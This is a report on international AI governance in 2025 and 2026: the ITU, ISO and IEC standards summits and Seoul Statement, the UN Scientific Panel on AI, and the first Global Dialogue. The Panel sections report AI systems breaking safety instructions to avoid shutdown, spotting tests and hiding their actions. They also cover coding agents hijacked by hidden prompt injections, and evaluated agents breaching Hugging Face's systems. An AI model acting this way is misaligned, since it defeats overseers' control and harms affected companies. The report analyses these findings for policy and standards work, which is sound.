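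The coordination committee could review standards regularly, without a central authority, if its members agreed to judge one another's standards as well as maintain the catalogue. However, ITU's description of the committee covers only data and contributions, and only contributing organisations have seats. The catalogue's entries also have no place for a laboratory to record that a standard it applied missed an obvious failure.

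A catalogue of existing standards helps people find gaps only as far as they know what to look for. If a search for tests of AI sabotage finds nothing, it may be that nobody has written one, or that a committee filed its work under a different name. The database's designers assigned nobody to find out which.

Some organisations look for gaps in a single subject or country. ISO, IEC, ITU and others have a joint project on deepfakes, which published a map of existing standards and a paper for policymakers in July 2025. In the United States, a research centre of the standards organisation ASTM International (2026) surveyed AI standards in March 2026 to set priorities for "advancing U.S. leadership in AI". It used public databases and advice from government, industry and universities. Such a survey can find gaps, but a national body will rank them by national interest, and a gap in frontier safety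 might matter more to the rest of the world than to the industry that builds the models.

### New Delhi and Geneva

The advisory body had also suggested a yearly standards summit, and the organisations took up this idea too. ITU counts a meeting in New Delhi in October 2024 as the first, but techUK (2025), Britain's technology trade association, calls the Seoul summit a year later the first. ITU organised the New Delhi meeting with ISO and IEC, and India hosted it during ITU's standards assembly, which meets every four years. The meeting came within weeks of the advisory body's report, so the organisers had probably planned it before they read the recommendation.

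The proposal for the database and the date of the next summit both came from New Delhi. On 14 October 2024 the three organisations announced that they would meet in Seoul. In the release, reprinted in The Auditor's *2025 International AI Standards Summit* (2024), they described the meeting as a direct response to a UN call for better AI governance through standards. They planned to focus on standards that promote safety, transparency and inclusivity (ANSI, *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration*, 2024).

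The Geneva meeting of July 2025 took place between the two summits, but ITU does not include it in the series. The organisers used the name "International AI Standards Exchange" only for 11 July, the day they launched the database. Workshops began on 8 July, and ITU notes that one of them, on trustworthy AI testing, explicitly aimed to identify gaps in testing methods. For that week at least, the organisers took on a task that the advisory body had wanted a permanent forum to perform.

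Speakers at a Geneva session on verification described one such gap. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates frontier models, discussed the safety policies in which AI companies set out their tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. These policies were voluntary and differed from company to company, according to Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, doubted that testing could work at all once systems became smarter than their testers. A standard could reduce the inconsistency Painter described, for example by setting a common format for reporting thresholds and results, but it would not answer Yampolskiy's objection.

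### The summit in Seoul

South Korea's standards agency hosted the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, and Prime Minister Kim Min-seok opened it. Metzger had explained in July that the organisers were asking their national members to choose their own delegations, because staff in Geneva could not know which people mattered in each country. The Council of Europe, the European human rights organisation, sent its deputy secretary general and reported that the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and the World Bank also sent representatives.

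Attendance was lower than first announced. On the opening morning, ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) announced more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's later *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) gives about 270 from 49 countries, compared with the 170 national members of ISO alone. The first figures were most likely registrations and the second arrivals, so ITU's are safer to use.

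The programme had four themes: governance and risk management, interoperability, infrastructure, and inclusion and training. Safety came under governance, along with regulation and ethics. The main result was the Seoul Statement, a text of about a page.

ISO's announcement of the Statement is timestamped 9 a.m. on the first day, so the three organisations must have settled the wording before the participants could discuss it. ITU later told its Council that the summit had "adopted" the text, but it contains commitments only from IEC, ISO and ITU, and none from IEEE, the IETF, governments or AI companies.

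### What the Seoul Statement requires

The organisations promise to "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions in standards development", as the advisory body had urged. A committee writing a standard for software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to consider how recruiters use the rankings as well as their accuracy. Engineers would probably need help from social scientists. The Statement does not say how many standards should change, or whether committees must revise those already in force.

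The promise on human rights is weaker. The organisations undertake only to "deepen the understanding" of how standards and human rights affect each other, which they could do by holding a workshop. The accompanying text says that standards "should" take account of human rights throughout the life of an AI system, but it does not require a committee to assess a standard's effect on rights before publishing it, and it does not name any particular rights or treaties.

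The organisations also commit to strengthening an inclusive community of people from different sectors to develop and apply AI standards. The accompanying text says their processes are already inclusive, so it is hard to tell what they would have to change. A travel fund for experts from poorer countries, or a fixed number of seats for civil society, would have been easier to check. ISO had some progress to report before Seoul. Cho said in July that developing countries made up more than a third of the roughly 60 members of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, though membership does not show who attends the meetings or writes the drafts.

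The last commitment is to more cooperation between governments and companies on training. The Statement sets no target and provides no money. Much of ITU's existing work might count towards the commitment. For example, ITU plans to work with Google's charitable arm to train teachers and set up school AI clubs in five African countries, although that scheme is more about AI skills than writing standards.

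It also has no deadlines, progress reports or list of standards to write. The organisations do not mention the database, the search for gaps or a further summit. They say that conformity assessment (testing, inspection or certification against a standard) builds trust, but none of the four commitments deals with it.

The Statement mentions safety only in its introduction, where the three organisations hope for a "safe, and secure digital future". The Compact had called for standards that uphold both safety and human rights, but the Statement includes a commitment on human rights and none on safety. It does not mention dangerous capabilities, thresholds or frontier models. An ISO committee could therefore fulfil all four commitments without starting work on any test that a frontier developer would find demanding.

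### Reactions to the summit

techUK welcomed the Statement as a sign that industry and international organisations were moving towards common standards. For a company that sells in several countries, common standards can mean fewer separate sets of requirements and lower compliance costs. This is the strongest commercial reason to support the summits, and it applies even if the shared standards are not strict.

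Human rights advocates wanted the Statement to go further. In *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025), the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, called it "an important first step". The group said that committees that overlook human rights can produce, for example, biometric standards without safeguards against bias and technical standards that make interception easier. It also criticised AI standards that defer to "applicable legal requirements". Under such a standard, the same face recognition system could comply in two countries even if people in one had far less protection. The group wanted committees to write human rights into the specifications themselves.

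*The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025), a commentary in Tech.eu, describes the Statement as sounding very European because it emphasizes how AI affects society. It warns that this agreement on paper will not give Europe influence unless Europe also has technical expertise and turns up early to the meetings where standards bodies do their work. Large European companies are well represented at these meetings, it adds, but start-ups often are not.

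Most of these reactions are from organisations that took part, so they are likely to be more favourable than those of people who stayed away. Even so, the two organisations that liked the Statement most described it as a signal or a first step, and neither named a standard it would change.

The organisers justify the summits by arguing that engineers cannot write good AI standards alone. Metzger argued at the database launch that standards bodies need to hear from governments, other international organisations and users, or they will not know what problems to solve. The ordinary committees of ISO and ITU are narrow and technical, and a summit brings in people who would never attend their meetings. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), who reported from Geneva in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Jamoussi later added the political argument that standards were the most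 practical starting point for cooperation on AI governance, where consensus had been "elusive".

Both arguments are reasonable, but they justify holding a meeting better than they justify this result. Before the summit, Cho said he had high expectations of a "tangible outcome". The database is tangible, though limited, but the Statement is a set of intentions, and nobody can yet point to a standard that resulted from it.

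### What followed in 2026

In January 2026 ITU sent the Statement to the advisory group that oversees its standards work. The accompanying document was for information and proposed no change to the way study groups write standards. ITU described the summit as annual in its March report, but there appears to have been no third summit in 2026. Instead, ITU included an "International AI Standards Track" in that year's AI for Good summit in Geneva, from 7 to 10 July.

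Part of the track addressed matters raised in Seoul. ITU's *International AI Standards Track during the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026) lists a half-hour session on human rights and AI standards, with speakers from IEC, ISO and ITU. The organisers scheduled much more time for technical subjects, including media authenticity, AI agents and telecoms networks.

The programme also included a workshop of more than three hours on testing and verifying frontier AI systems, on the afternoon of 7 July. ITU put it in a segment on "areas for future AI standards work", alongside quantum computing and brain–computer interfaces, which suggests that ITU thinks most standards for frontier testing have yet to be written. The workshop fell on the second day of the first Global Dialogue, in the same conference centre, so diplomats interested in both may have had to choose between them.

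Other sessions were closer to ITU's existing standards. A seminar on 10 July covered monitoring AI systems for declining performance and using AI to design and run tests, according to *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), a report from RCC, a regional organisation of communications authorities. Network operators need to know when a model has stopped working well, which is a different question from whether a model that works well is dangerous.

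ITU also created two focus groups, which do preparatory work on standards but cannot approve them. One deals with embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The other works on ways to verify the identity of AI agents, which carry out tasks across websites and software with little supervision. That group's backers include Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea. If an agent caused damage, a reliable identity could help investigators find out who was running it, but it would not prevent the damage, and a criminal could run an agent outside the system.

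The most concrete follow-up concerns F.748.44, the benchmark from the worked example. Stokel-Walker reports that its backers are turning the standard into a working test system, which they describe as global public infrastructure for AI evaluation. In July 2026, they launched an international project in Geneva to develop it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, leads the work.

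With a shared test system, a regulator in one country could use results from another, and governments would not have to rely on developers' own figures. But Stokel-Walker points out that whoever designs the tests has considerable influence over what counts as a good model. American developers may be reluctant to accept results from a Chinese-led system, even if the tests are sound.

As ITU describes it, F.748.44 covers understanding, generation and reasoning, so tests that followed it closely would measure those abilities and miss the dangers that matter most in frontier models. To add tests for deception or for help with weapons, ITU's members would have to revise the standard or write a new one. They would first need to agree on which of these dangers the evidence supports, and that may be hard. Metzger said in Geneva that a more fragmented world had made it "much more difficult to reach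 consensus".

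## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is responsible for giving governments a shared account of the evidence. This can help standards committees, whose members can agree on a test for a danger more easily if they already agree that the danger is real. The Panel published its first report in July 2026 and, in September, a shorter brief on AI agents that broke into another company's systems. It has no formal part in writing standards, so someone has to bring its findings to the committees.

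### How resolution 79/325 set up the Panel

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and so do not represent their governments or employers. The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Governments could nominate candidates, but he only had to give their nominations "due consideration". No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

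Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them while they serve. The UN General Assembly did not specify which interests disqualify someone, who decides, or whether the public can see the declarations. Its resolution does not bar an employee of an AI company from declaring her job and shares and then helping to assess that company's models.

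The Panel must produce one summary report a year and can add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its task is to synthesise and analyse "existing research", so it has no mandate to test models itself. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel could report that a certain safeguard fails in most published tests, but it could not tell governments to ban the models that rely on it.

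The Panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its members elected Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Panel also presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue.

The Assembly provided no new money, so support from UN staff has to come from existing resources. Donors must give openly. The Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at the review of the Compact, before the current members' terms end in February 2029.

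Negotiators changed the Panel's mandate in the summer of 2025. A June draft from the UN General Assembly (2025) called for "scientific assessments" and did not mention geographic balance in the sentence that created the Panel. By July, a later draft from the UN General Assembly (2025) required the assessments to be "evidence-based", added balanced geographic representation and explicitly limited the Panel's activities to the non-military domain.

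### What changed from the advisory body's plan

In recommendation 1, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI asked for the panel to issue three kinds of publication. An annual report would survey AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, including where scientists agreed and where more research was needed. Quarterly digests would cover uses of AI that help with development goals. Ad hoc reports would cover emerging issues, in particular new risks or significant gaps in governance.

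Governments kept the annual report and merged the other two proposed reports into optional briefs. The Panel can choose its subjects more freely as a result, but it no longer has an explicit task of warning about gaps in governance. The requirement to avoid prescribing policy, which is not in recommendation 1, makes such a warning harder to write.

The most important loss for standards is the panel's seat in the proposed standards exchange. Resolution 79/325 does not mention standards. It encourages UN agencies, including ITU, to consider the Panel's work, but only when they build AI capacity. An ITU study group on testing AI models therefore has no instruction to read the Panel's reports.

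### The vote on the members

The Secretary-General chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The United States then asked for a recorded vote on the list. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, for terms starting on 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states were not recorded as voting.

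The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Inquirer reports that the United States also objected that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies that deal with AI, and that the selection had not been transparent. The UN's summary of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote.

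Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing a possible conflict of interest from his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one name without withholding support from the other 39.

The members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, the most that the resolution allows, although the United States voted against the Panel. The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, and Guterres attended in New York. Most members probably joined remotely, since the Panel's website describes a gathering in Madrid in April as their first in person.

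### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue. The members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They reviewed published research, citing more than 380 sources, and ran no experiments. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Unlike climate assessments, it does not rate the Panel's confidence in each finding, so readers have to check the cited sources to judge the strength of the evidence.

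The report covers seven domains:

- AI science and where it may be heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Frontier safety therefore shares about 35 pages with crop forecasts, machine translation and AI toys.

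The Panel finds that progress in AI capabilities has not slowed and may be accelerating. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. These results measure performance on tests, and the Panel warns that models can memorise the answers to public tests.

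The findings on deception are more worrying. The Panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that models may detect when someone is testing them. A model that can do both might hide a dangerous ability during an evaluation and use it later. The Panel adds that people increasingly observe deception in practice, but its source is a 2024 survey, which cannot show how common deception was in 2026 models.

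At the launch, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This conclusion can be true even if a catastrophe is unlikely.

The report treats reliability partly as a matter of factual accuracy. Language models learn to produce fluent text, but many changes to a sentence, such as replacing one person's name with another's, make it false while leaving it fluent. Reliability is a more serious problem in agents, which act as well as write. Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, though the average may be much lower.

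The Panel is less certain about biological weapons. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use a bioengineered agent, but that researchers poorly understand how large the risk is and when it could lead to an intentional pandemic. It also treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate where the military is involved, so it can assess how a terrorist group might misuse a model but not how an army might.

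### What the report says about tests and standards

The companies that build frontier models also design most of the methods for evaluating the models' safety. The Panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some developers have held back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or external verification.

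The Panel describes three ways to improve this:

- Evaluators can replace fixed questions with tasks that a system has to carry out in a changing environment, although such tests cost more to build.
- Researchers can look inside a model for signs of dishonesty, but independent researchers need deeper access to closed models to do so.
- Developers and regulators can monitor systems after release, through incident reports and anonymised data on how people use them.

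The Panel also wants evaluators to assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. This would change many existing tests. A model that only answers questions may be fairly harmless, but the same model could break into a network if it had a password and internet access. Both versions would get the same score under a standard that covers only the model.

The report discusses standards only in general terms. The Panel calls for evaluation standards for agents to mature "alongside deployment rather than after it", and argues that shared international standards could reduce a race to the bottom between companies and countries. It lists IEEE and the ISO and IEC committee SC 42 among the venues where experts already talk, but finds all these venues partial and ad hoc. It suggests a UN platform as one promising option for more continuous discussion. These passages come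 close to recommending policy.

### When evidence arrives too late

The Panel calls its central problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the technology develops so fast that firm evidence may arrive too late to act on.

Researchers might suspect that a new kind of agent will resist being switched off. If a government acts at once, it might require a test that measures the wrong thing, which would cost developers money and falsely reassure the public. If it waits for firm evidence, researchers have to obtain the agent, design experiments, publish the results and repeat them on other models. By then companies may have built the agent into hospitals and power grids, and the clearest evidence may come from an accident.

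The Panel's figures illustrate the delay. It gave 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam in July 2026. In November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

Thematic briefs can make the Panel's findings available sooner. The Panel released the first on 21 September 2026. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present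 in this incident.

The Panel considered two lessons from the breach. The more ordinary one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious possibility is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and the Panel did not predict a severe loss of control. But within months, the Panel moved the discussion beyond laboratory experiments in a text it marked as unedited.

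The dilemma is less severe for measures that governments can easily reverse. Governments need less evidence to justify requiring developers to report how they tested a model than to justify banning it, and the reports would add to the evidence. A standard for such reports could be a reasonable early step even if experts still disagree about how dangerous the models are.

### Two other scientific assessments

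The closest equivalent to the Panel is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition (2025) and had full discretion over its content. Thirty countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the advisory body cited as a precedent, gives governments a much larger role. They help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists assess the evidence.

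| | Scientific Panel | *International AI Safety Report* | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of advanced AI | Climate change |
| Experts | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints | About 100 contributors to the 2025 edition | Scientists, under leaders whom governments appoint |
| Governments' role in the text | None | Their nominees advise; the experts decide | Review of drafts and line-by-line approval of the summary |
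| Pace | One report a year, plus briefs | Editions in 2025 and 2026 | Six to seven years per cycle |

The Safety Report is the better source for readers interested only in frontier models, because it has a narrower subject and more contributors. The Panel has a broader political base, since the 193-member UN General Assembly created it and appointed its members. Governments that never attended the safety summits may therefore find the Panel's report easier to accept.

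The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because they share a chair and the Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma. At a February 2026 session on the Safety Report, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio highlighted the rapid rise of autonomous agents, which reduce human oversight, as a new risk. In July the Panel also devoted a whole section to these agents.

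### Independence and political legitimacy

Tony Oweke, who previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, sets out the main argument about the Panel's design in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In his view, too much government involvement makes scientific findings less credible, but scientists working in complete isolation may produce findings that no government uses. The IPCC manages this tension through elaborate procedures, but these bring long delays and increasingly difficult approval sessions.

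Governments disagreed in the negotiations over how much influence they should have on the Panel. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted a greater say in nominations and a limited way for governments to guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they left the Panel's rules of procedure out of the resolution. In the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

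Supporters of the Panel's independence can reply that government approval would destroy its main advantage, speed. Line-by-line approval would also give every government a chance to weaken findings about its own companies. The American worry about authoritarian influence is another argument against line-by-line approval, since China and Russia would gain the same power over the text as the United States.

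Britain took a middle position after the vote in February. According to UN records, its representative urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. This would answer part of Oweke's concern without giving governments control of the findings. Governments can also question the co-chairs when they brief the Assembly, but cannot change the report there.

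Independence from companies is harder to secure. According to Oweke's analysis, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. They may know things about frontier models that academics do not, but their employers have an interest in how the Panel describes the risks. Funding also raises a question about independence. The preliminary report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors.

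Ahmed (2026) made a more specific criticism in September, alleging in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. Ahmed also reports that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties do not make a finding wrong, and the brief on OpenAI's agents was unflattering to the company. But the resolution relies on disclosures, which can reassure outsiders only if they are public.

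Government approval matters less for technical standards than for climate targets. A committee can adopt a definition because it is clear and useful, even if no minister has endorsed it. The resolution gives the Panel's conflict-of-interest rules only a few lines, but they are important because a company that dislikes a proposed test could object to it by citing a suspected conflict.

### From a finding to a standard

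The September brief contains a good candidate for a standard. Under the definition that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses, people have lost control of an AI system that acts on its own when they can't reliably direct, constrain or stop it. To become part of an international standard, the definition would have to go through several steps:

1. The Panel publishes it. This has happened, and using a definition in a report does not prescribe policy.
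2. Someone takes it to a standards body. Nobody has this duty, because the standards exchange does not exist. Informal routes do. Two of the nine UN staff who served as rapporteurs for the preliminary report came from ITU, and a Panel member could join the AI committee of her national standards body.
3. Researchers turn the words into a measurement. They might give an agent a long task, order it to stop at random moments and count how often it obeys within a minute, including when it has reason to think that nobody is watching. Several laboratories would have to get similar results on the same agent. Resolution 79/325 does not assign or fund this work.
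4. A national standards body or an ITU member makes a formal proposal, experts draft the text and the members approve it. This machinery exists, though it is slow.
5. Laboratories apply the standard and report where it fails, so that the committee can revise it. A committee can collect such reports from its own members, but the shared standards database has no place for them.

A definition could skip most of the third step, because a terminology standard does not have to specify a test. A committee would still have to agree on what "reliably" means. A chatbot developer might call an agent reliable if it ignores one order to stop in a thousand, but the operator of a power station would not.

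The Panel could make the missing steps easier without a new mandate. It can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, so it could ask members of SC 42 what a finding must contain for them to use it. It could also write a brief on how to test agents. The subjects it named in July for future briefs include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not methods for testing frontier models.

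A later brief, on AI capacity, comes closer to a test method. According to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network (UNIN) dated 20 November 2026, users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little data. The Panel points to evaluation sets that countries develop with native speakers. A standards committee could turn this into a requirement fairly directly by asking developers to test a model's refusals in several languages, using prompts written by native speakers, and to publish the results for each language.

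## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance partly so that governments could discuss, with one another and with companies and civil society, how much of a given danger to accept. The Panel can tell governments what researchers know about a danger, but governments have to make that decision themselves. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

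### What resolution 79/325 allows

Under resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. It alternates between Geneva and New York and always takes place alongside another UN event, which in 2026 was ITU's AI for Good summit. Two days is short for 193 governments, since a three-minute speech from each would take almost ten hours.

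Each session must include a segment for senior government representatives, a presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions. The Dialogue is open to "all relevant stakeholders" as well as governments, but the Assembly did not specify who counts as relevant or how to divide speaking time.

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics, for which the resolution gives a broad list:

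- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI
- its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- the compatibility of different approaches to governing it
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The only required outcome of the first session was a summary by the co-chairs, which commits no government to anything. The co-chairs of the second session must also consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into the review of the Compact.

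Negotiators had considered a stronger outcome in a July 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), under which governments would negotiate a declaration that other stakeholders could endorse. The declaration would not have been binding either, but it would have shown which AI developers were willing to endorse it. The final text does not provide for a declaration.

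The Dialogue's future is also uncertain, because the Assembly may decide at the Compact review whether to continue it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that some participants at a July 2026 meeting of AI policy specialists understood the mandate to cover only one more session.

### The missing incident reports

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed two meetings a year in recommendation 2, one mostly about opportunities and the other mostly about risks. Governments kept the mix of participants and the link to the Panel, but they cut the meetings to one a year and did not reserve it for risks.

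The resolution also left out the most practical task in the advisory body's recommendation, which was for governments to voluntarily share significant AI incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" the ability of state agencies to respond. If an AI agent spread through a small country's hospital computers faster than its cybersecurity agency could remove it, the government could have used the forum to explain which defences failed, and others could have checked their own hospitals. Under the resolution, participants instead share "best practices and lessons learned". A government can still describe an incident in a speech, but there is no common format for the details and nobody has to follow them up. Many governments would also hesitate to admit a security failure in a public session.

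Even two meetings a year would have been too few for urgent warnings. They would have been more useful for finding patterns, such as a failure that had occurred in several countries and that an existing standard did not cover.

Several speakers in Geneva said there was no reliable way to share lessons and warnings about AI. In the session on safety, an adviser from the United Arab Emirates pointed out that nothing guarantees that lessons from a failure in one country will reach regulators elsewhere (United Nations transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*). Latvia's representative described finding millions of articles from a disinformation network while gathering data to train a language model, and said there was no channel for warning others.

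Incident sharing may also be easier for the United States to accept than shared rules. A month before the Geneva meeting, a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

### Who went to Geneva

At the close of the meeting, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia cited more than 4,200 registered participants and nearly 170 member states, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' later summary lists more than 3,000 participants, 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The lower figures probably reflect actual attendance, in which case about 30 member states did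 not attend.

The United States took part, although it had spoken against the Dialogue in the Security Council the day before its launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The US sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, rather than a minister. Tanner and colleagues report that she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and to focus on helping countries build capacity, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

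The United States and China were much less visible in the almost three-hour session on safety, where no official from either country spoke. Nobody from a company that builds frontier models spoke either. This matters more for frontier safety than the absence of 30 member states, because the people in the room could not change how the leading developers test their models or when they release them.

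Some people who wanted to attend could not, including a researcher from an Indian centre for responsible AI who failed to get a visa at short notice. A colleague read out her statement. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the sessions on AI's effects and on bridging AI divides took place at the same time on the first afternoon, which made it hard for small delegations to attend both.

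The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap, because a regulator without staff who can test a model has to take the developer's word that it is safe. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, described the lack of oversight capacity as one of the least-discussed AI divides, eTrade for all reported.

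### Connecting national rules

The safety session dealt mainly with interoperability, which here means countries keep their own rules but can use one another's evidence. Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-chaired it, proposed "minimum viable interoperability" before the 2027 Dialogue. Governments would start with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in several languages. Later they could recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates.

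If interoperability worked, a developer could have a model tested in Japan and submit the results to a regulator in Brazil, who would understand the terms and how the testers reached their scores. Brazil could still ban the model, and its representative insisted in the session that interoperability must not restrict a state's right to choose its own rules.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said that shared terms would not be enough. His company had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different laws and standards, and found this harder than expected. He said that transparency in an ISO standard means a model has to be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means a company has to provide evidence such as system logs. Ahmed wanted experts to compare the individual controls, the specific things a company has to do. The shared standards database could help them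 find the documents, but they would have to make the comparison themselves.

Japan's representative, Yoichi Iida, said that officials had started comparing the Hiroshima Process, a code for AI developers that began in the G7 group of rich democracies, with a framework from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He said they had found many more similarities than gaps. But both texts are voluntary, so the comparison may be little help in judging how easily officials could align binding laws.

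Most speakers who discussed the question rejected a single set of rules for all countries, but Leonardo Cervera Navas, from the EU's data protection authority, wanted basic AI rules to apply everywhere. He argued that flying is safe because all countries follow the same safety rules. The adviser from the United Arab Emirates warned that a single standard could become the lowest common denominator. Both could be right about different subjects. Countries have good reasons to disagree about how a court should use AI, but fewer reasons to want different methods for checking whether an agent stops when told to.

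### Testing and the speed of standards

Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, offered weather forecasting as an example for AI testing to follow. Countries trust one another's forecasts partly because meteorologists use shared standards to compare each forecast with the weather that follows. The same method works for AI systems that predict the weather, but it is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities, because testers need to find out whether a model can help with an attack before one happens.

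Several governments wanted more independent testing. France called for collective evaluation of models before release and wanted UN organisations to help draft common safety and security standards. Pakistan's representative said countries cannot trust what they cannot assess, and that testing ability remains concentrated where companies build the technology. He wanted safety policy to include shared tools and expertise.

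The head of Credal AI, a software company, cited the Model Context Protocol, a way to connect AI systems to other software, as an example of how quickly a technical standard can spread without the UN. It became the usual method worldwide within about 18 months because it saved companies from building a separate connection for every tool. But its designers had not included adequate rules on what an AI system was authorised to do, and had to add them later. The example supports fast, open standards when they solve a problem that developers already have, which a strict test for dangerous capabilities does not.

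### Risk thresholds

The advisory body's report wanted the policy dialogue to discuss risk thresholds and safety frameworks across countries at an early stage, although recommendation 2 does not include thresholds among the dialogue's four purposes. For example, one country might require extra safeguards as soon as a model gives a novice any real help with making a pathogen, while another might wait until the model gives more help than a textbook does. Governments could begin by listing each country's threshold, who measures it and what a developer must do when a model reaches it, without having to agree on one level at their first meeting.

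The Geneva session did not produce such a list. The only speaker in the safety session to propose a threshold rule was a Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, who said that nobody should deploy a system whose risk exceeds a level set by the government. The member did not specify a level, and no later speaker took up the proposal. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, came closest when its representative called for red lines that all countries help to develop, and for stricter standards as agents become more autonomous, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars.

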